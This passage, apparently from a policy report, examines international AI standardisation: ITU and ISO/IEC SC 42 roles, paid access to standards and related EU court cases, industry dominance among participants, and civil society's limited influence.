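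These arguments were part of the context for the ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The conference, the agency's highest authority, meets every four years. According to Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026), Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin said at the opening that countries were starting the next phase of digital change from vastly different positions. She asked delegates how to help these countries with technologies that advance faster than institutions can adapt.

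*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that delegates agreed the ITU should promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international standards, and help developing countries acquire the skills to benefit. The wording links standards and best practices to more efficient and resilient information and communication technologies. Under this wording, the ITU does not become the lead body for AI standards in general, and ISO and IEC are not asked to give up any work.

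The full decisions may go further, but only authorised ITU users can read the provisional text, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The article reports that 179 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. It also describes a dispute before the conference over how large a role the ITU should have in running the internet. The Internet Society, a non-profit, opposed proposals to extend the agency's remit to matters that technical bodies already handle. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how delegates resolved the dispute.

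### Who prefers which organisation

Business groups tend to favour ISO and IEC. The International Chamber of Commerce's policy paper *AI governance and standards* (2025) calls ISO/IEC 42001 the cornerstone of the core AI standards and asks that regional standards be identical to ISO/IEC ones wherever possible. It also warns about participants who use standards projects to pursue policy or trade interests. However, it objects mainly to divergent national and regional rules, and it names the ITU among the prominent international and market-driven bodies.

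The US government has been blunter. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 listed the ITU among the international bodies working on AI governance, and complained that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation or had come under the influence of Chinese companies. China, by contrast, called in 2023 for an international institution to govern AI within the UN framework. It also takes part in technical committees. It hosted SC 42's first meeting, and its count of 78 standards suggests that it sees no need to choose between these committees and the UN.

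Much of this disagreement is about who should govern AI, a wider question than who should write its standards. A government can want the UN to set political principles and still prefer ISO and IEC for audit rules. Governments may also prefer the body where they have more influence. The United States holds the chair and secretariat of SC 42, while a country with no leadership role there loses little by supporting the ITU.

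### Where the work overlaps

The work of the ITU and SC 42 is divided most clearly by subject. The ITU focuses on telecommunications, including the use of AI to run networks, while SC 42 focuses on vocabulary, risk, management systems and auditing. Few people would expect the ITU to rewrite ISO/IEC 42001, or SC 42 to specify how a mobile network should use AI.

The boundary is much less clear when AI is applied in a particular sector. In Doha the ITU's members made smart cities, digital twins and the internet of things a priority, all subjects on which ISO, IEC or JTC 1 also have committees. The ITU also works on the authenticity of AI-generated media, which is close to the work of JTC 1's subcommittee for audio and pictures.

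ISO, IEC and the ITU share a patent policy and have a standing group to coordinate their programmes, but they remain separate organisations with separate members. Seizo Onoe, who directs the ITU's standards bureau, said at the database launch that no single organisation could cover every area of the technology. The demonstration used health as its example, and the search found three standards from IEEE. SC 42 also has a joint group on AI in health informatics, so a health ministry using the database may well have to compare documents from several organisations before choosing one.

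## The objections: paid access and who does the writing

A ministry comparing such documents could download most of the ITU's for free but would have to buy most of SC 42's. Critics object both to the charge and to how much of the writing company employees do. It is hard to fix both problems at once because sales help fund the system, and if that income disappeared, companies would be among the most likely to replace it.

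### What the standards cost

ISO/IEC 42001 has 51 pages and costs 225 Swiss francs (CHF) from ISO (2023). IEC (2023) charges CHF 155 for the 26 pages of 23894. ISO's *Responsible AI governance and impact standards package* combines 42001 with 42005 for CHF 365, a tenth off the list price. At these prices, from the first half of 2026, a small company such as the recruitment firm would pay CHF 520 for a basic set:

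| Document | Price |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989, vocabulary | Free |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42005, management system and impact assessment | CHF 365 |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk | CHF 155 |
| **Total** | **CHF 520** |

To test its model for bias, the firm would probably also want SC 42's specification on treating unwanted bias, which the Latvian standards body, LVS, sells for about €140.

Prices also vary between national editions. An Irish online shop sells Standards Australia's *AS ISO/IEC 23894:2023* (2023), an identical adoption of the risk standard, for €87.11 before tax. It charges €308.83, about three and a half times as much, for the same guidance in BSI's British edition, *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024).

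For a company, CHF 520 is small compared with the cost of the staff time a management system takes. The price matters more to people who have no business reason to buy. A rejected applicant who wanted to know what the firm's certificate meant would have to pay CHF 225 to read the requirements. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) recommends a free online course on 42001, but anyone disputing a certificate needs the exact wording.

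The ITU has offered free access to its standards since 2007. It can afford this because member states and companies fund its standards work through contributions and membership fees.

### The toy standards case

The argument for free access is strongest when a standard has legal effect, since people should be able to read the rules that bind or protect them. In 2018 two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards on toys and chemicals. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN, which held the copyright. *Is it really all about the money?*, a legal article on the case, describes how the two groups then went to court.

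They lost in the EU's General Court but won in the Court of Justice on 5 March 2024. According to the Court's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced, harmonised standards can spell out people's rights and obligations under EU legislation, so citizens may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

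Both sides claimed some success. In *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC welcomed the Court's decision to reject its Advocate General's proposal to strip harmonised standards of copyright altogether. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) quoted the applicants' lawyers, who expected "a full reset of the European Standardisation System". An analysis in Verfassungsblog (2024) pointed out that the Court had ruled only on a request for documents and had left open whether the EU must publish harmonised standards in full and whether readers may copy them.

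On 27 September 2024 the European Commission granted access to international standards that belong to ISO and IEC, and on 6 December the two organisations asked the General Court to annul that decision. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025), they argued that the Commission had failed to consult them and had not considered the effect on international relations. They also argued that it should have assessed the public interest in international standards separately from the interest in harmonised ones.

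The last point matters most for SC 42, because Europe can adopt an ISO/IEC text word for word. If the Commission then cites the text as a harmonised standard, it becomes part of EU law while ISO and IEC still sell it. Their case for charging is weaker there, since citizens need to be able to read the law whoever wrote it. Their case is stronger for ISO/IEC 42001, because companies can ignore that standard without losing anything under the AI Act, and the 2024 ruling gives nobody a right to read it for free.

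European law on the subject may change again. Adach (2026) reported for the advocacy group OpenForum Europe, in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, that by October 2026 the Commission had proposed a new regulation on standardisation to replace the one from 2012.

### Who would pay instead

Standards bodies answer that sales fund their work, and *Is it really all about the money?* confirms that the European ones do rely on this income. It helps to pay the staff who organise ballots, edit drafts and maintain the texts, while employers generally cover the experts' salaries and travel. Without it, standards bodies would need more money from governments, members or sponsors. Higher membership fees would keep out more of the small organisations that critics want to bring in, so free access would work best with public funding.

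At its plenary in Berlin in April 2023, SC 42 backed a request to make one of its standards, 22989, freely available, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. ISO and IEC agreed, and *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available* (Chatterjee, 2023) reported the release on 15 September. The standard had been on sale for 14 months. Not every seller makes the change obvious. In June 2026, ANSI's paid package *ISO/IEC 42001 / ISO/IEC 22989 / ISO/IEC 23894* still included 22989.

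The release shows that ISO and IEC can make exceptions, but a vocabulary is an easy exception to make. Other SC 42 standards rely on its terms, so giving it away may help sell them. In information security, ISO and IEC likewise give away the vocabulary, ISO/IEC 27000, and sell the requirements, ISO/IEC 27001. The most natural standard to make free next would be ISO/IEC 23053, SC 42's framework for describing machine-learning systems, which many of its other standards also build on.

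It says less about 42001, which probably brings in steady income because every company seeking certification has to consult it. A compromise would be to let anyone read 42001 online while charging for copies, as ISO did with some medical standards during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### What it takes to join

Experts usually take part in SC 42 through a national body. They join the national committee that follows SC 42, often called a mirror committee, and the national body can then nominate them to a working group. The mirror committee also agrees on the country's position before a vote.

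*Bias baked in*, a January 2025 study by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that national bodies charge membership fees and that experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels. One participant from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents. SC 42's members can avoid the cost of flights by attending its plenaries online, but they still have to commit the time.

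Time is the largest burden on participants. In interviews for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 Oxford study by Roberts and Ziosi, one interviewee estimated that newcomers need more than 18 months to feel comfortable with the process. Another contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggle to find five hours. These are individual impressions, but even a much smaller gap would matter in a process that depends on reading long drafts and answering hundreds of comments.

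Large companies can justify the expense because a standard close to their existing practice costs them little to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Corporate Europe Observatory that firms submit their internal policies as raw material for drafts. A company with offices in several countries can also join several mirror committees. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that "they all have the same line manager".

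This partly undermines SC 42's claim of one country, one vote. Thirteen countries' votes could be enough to block a standard. A company with staff on 13 mirror committees could not control those votes, because other members of each committee would have to agree. But it could make the same argument in all 13, which a charity with one expert cannot do.

### Counting the experts

SC 42 publishes no breakdown of its experts by employer. The latest figures that Corporate Europe Observatory could find for ISO came from a 2004 study, in which industry and consultants made up half the participants, academics less than a tenth and non-governmental organisations 3%. The study predates SC 42 by 14 years and covers ISO as a whole.

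Corporate Europe Observatory therefore made its own count, but of JTC 21, the European committee. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21, then added others from posts and conference profiles. They found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. They also examined mirror committees in three countries whose standards bodies publish their membership:

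| Committee | Industry | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21, sample of 143 | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| United Kingdom, 89 members | More than half | About a fifth | 2 people |
| Netherlands, 52 members | 30 people | No figure | No figure |

The JTC 21 sample is missing at least 57 people, since the Commission put the committee's size at more than 200. The researchers also could not confirm everyone's membership. Consultants may be over-represented because they have a commercial reason to advertise this kind of work. The 78 people from companies and consultancies should not be treated as one bloc, because a company that builds AI may want light requirements, while a consultancy that sells compliance advice can profit from heavier ones.

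The figures for the mirror committees apply to SC 42 better than the headline figure of 55% does, because national bodies commonly use one committee to follow both the European and the international work. In Britain, for example, BSI's AI committee, ART/1, is responsible for the national edition of 23894, which SC 42 wrote. If companies supply more than half the members of such committees, they are well placed to influence how Britain, France or the Netherlands votes in SC 42.

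Companies may be even more dominant in SC 42's working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that participants at the international level came almost exclusively from large technology companies, but one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees called AI the most diverse standards process they had ever joined. Neither impression is backed by a count. The evidence about the leadership is firmer. Corporate Europe Observatory identified SC 42's chair as a vice-president in Huawei's research arm and found convenors from Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia. It also reported that a Microsoft employee had edited 42001. A list of offices by country leaves out these affiliations and counts the chair only as American.

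It is harder to show whether this has weakened the standards. An expert active in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry lobbying had often kept ISO/IEC standards at the level of recommendations. Only two of SC 42's five main standards contain auditable requirements, which fits that account, but guidance is also a normal choice for a young technology. The same expert criticised SC 42 for accepting a definition of risk that lets companies weigh people's rights against profit. AI companies did not invent this definition, which ISO used in its general risk standard long before SC 42 existed. But they had little reason to challenge it, and the expert said nobody in SC 42 did until the issue arose in Europe.

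JTC 21 also has protections that SC 42 lacks. EU law gives small firms, consumers, workers and environmental groups a right to representation in European standards work. The EU helps fund four organisations that speak for them, though the organisations cannot vote. The Commission can also intervene. Hennessy and Mügge report in their 2026 study, *European standardization in flux*, that it has taken part in working-group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. They warn that too much intervention could damage the legitimacy of European standards. SC 42 has too little public oversight, because no public authority has to approve its texts before companies use them.

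### Fairness as a test case

Roberts and Ziosi studied how far international standards can help to govern advanced AI. They interviewed 50 experts, including people who write standards, people in competing organisations, and users in government and business. They sought a wide range of views rather than a representative sample, so their results are better evidence of which problems exist than of how common those problems are. Their test case was fairness and bias in large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

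Bias is easier to measure in a model with one task. The recruitment firm can compare two selection rates, then adjust the data, the training or the scores. If it asked a chatbot to summarise applications instead, the summaries might describe women's experience in weaker terms, and the firm would have no single rate to compare. The same chatbot could also serve thousands of other companies, each with different ideas of fairness, and its developer might update it every few weeks.

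The interviewees credited ISO, IEC and the ITU with a good reputation among governments and industry, robust procedures, broad international membership and a record of standards that people use. They also described four weaknesses.

Some companies had begun to use 42001, but most international AI standards had few users. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes publish similar guidance, often faster, and companies feel overwhelmed by the choice. Laws and certification could increase demand. However, a certificate for a language model may lose its value when the model is next updated, which is a reason to certify the organisation instead, as 42001 does.

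Civil society, small firms and poorer countries were under-represented among participants. Delegations from richer countries were larger and more active, while members from poorer ones often abstained. Industry's influence was also uneven. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. These companies have little tradition of working in standards bodies and prefer faster forums, which helps explain why some are now setting up their own.

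Standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, but fairness often depends on values and cannot be settled that way. One SC 42 report treats bias as a special case of inaccuracy and does not address fairness directly. Laws also differ between countries. If 33 of the recruitment firm's 200 female applicants had scored high enough, their success rate would be 82.5% of the men's, enough to pass the 80% rule of thumb used in the United States. British law has no such safe margin, and one interviewee said that a standard based on the American rule would be illegal to use there.

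Standards projects that take years cannot keep up with AI models that change every few months, and wider participation can slow the work further. Some interviewees complained that people who could attend only occasionally reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Standards bodies have faster procedures, but these allow less scrutiny and make it easier for one company to get its own text adopted.

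Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies such as ISO and IEC should focus on well-established problems and management practices, and leave detailed tests to more agile partners. This advice is sensible on speed but does less for fairness, because someone would still have to decide how much bias is acceptable.

### What civil society can do in SC 42

SC 42 has made several efforts to include other groups. It has liaisons with consumer and trade-union organizations and with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, and in 2021 it approved another with Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in Europe. It holds free public workshops twice a year, and several of its projects grew out of them, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Its business plan also lists outreach as a continuing task. ISO's *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance*, a policy brief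 that SC 42's leaders reviewed, describes standards bodies as a "structured, neutral platform" for technical experts, regulators, consumers and civil society.

The voting rules can fairly be called "neutral", but some groups can less easily afford to take part. Liaisons have no vote, so a trade union or consumer group that loses an argument in the working group must persuade national bodies to take up its objection. Those bodies decide their positions in mirror committees, which have very few civil society members in the countries that publish figures. A workshop can suggest a project, but the people who take part over the next two or three years decide what the standard will require.

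A vote would help civil society less than paid staff would, because the main decisions come early, in working groups, where liaison experts can already propose text. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting feedback and taking part in meetings is a full-time job, and she was speaking only of the European committees. Camille Dornier, who used to follow JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that following SC 42 as well would mean doubling the resources. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and participants from poorer countries, but found few examples of such grants.

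SC 42 still needs companies to take part. The Commission defended their majority in JTC 21 as "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical", and the point applies equally to SC 42. People who build AI systems know which records a company can keep, which tests it can repeat and which requirements would produce only paperwork. Without them, SC 42 could easily write a standard that no company was able to follow. But a committee can have this expertise without companies supplying most of its members. Technical expertise is also a weak reason to let companies decide how much harm to applicants or patients is acceptable, since engineers have no special expertise in that.

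SC 42 has started to look at how people join. In April 2025, according to ETUC, the committee's members discussed a Canadian paper on making participation easier, then surveyed national bodies on how they recruit and keep new members. JTC 21 went further that year and asked its own members about their origin, their skills, the time they spent and the interests they represented. SC 42 could run the same survey and publish the totals without naming anyone, which would replace much of the guesswork about its 800 experts.

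On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of harmonised AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her office oversees EU institutions and has no authority over SC 42.
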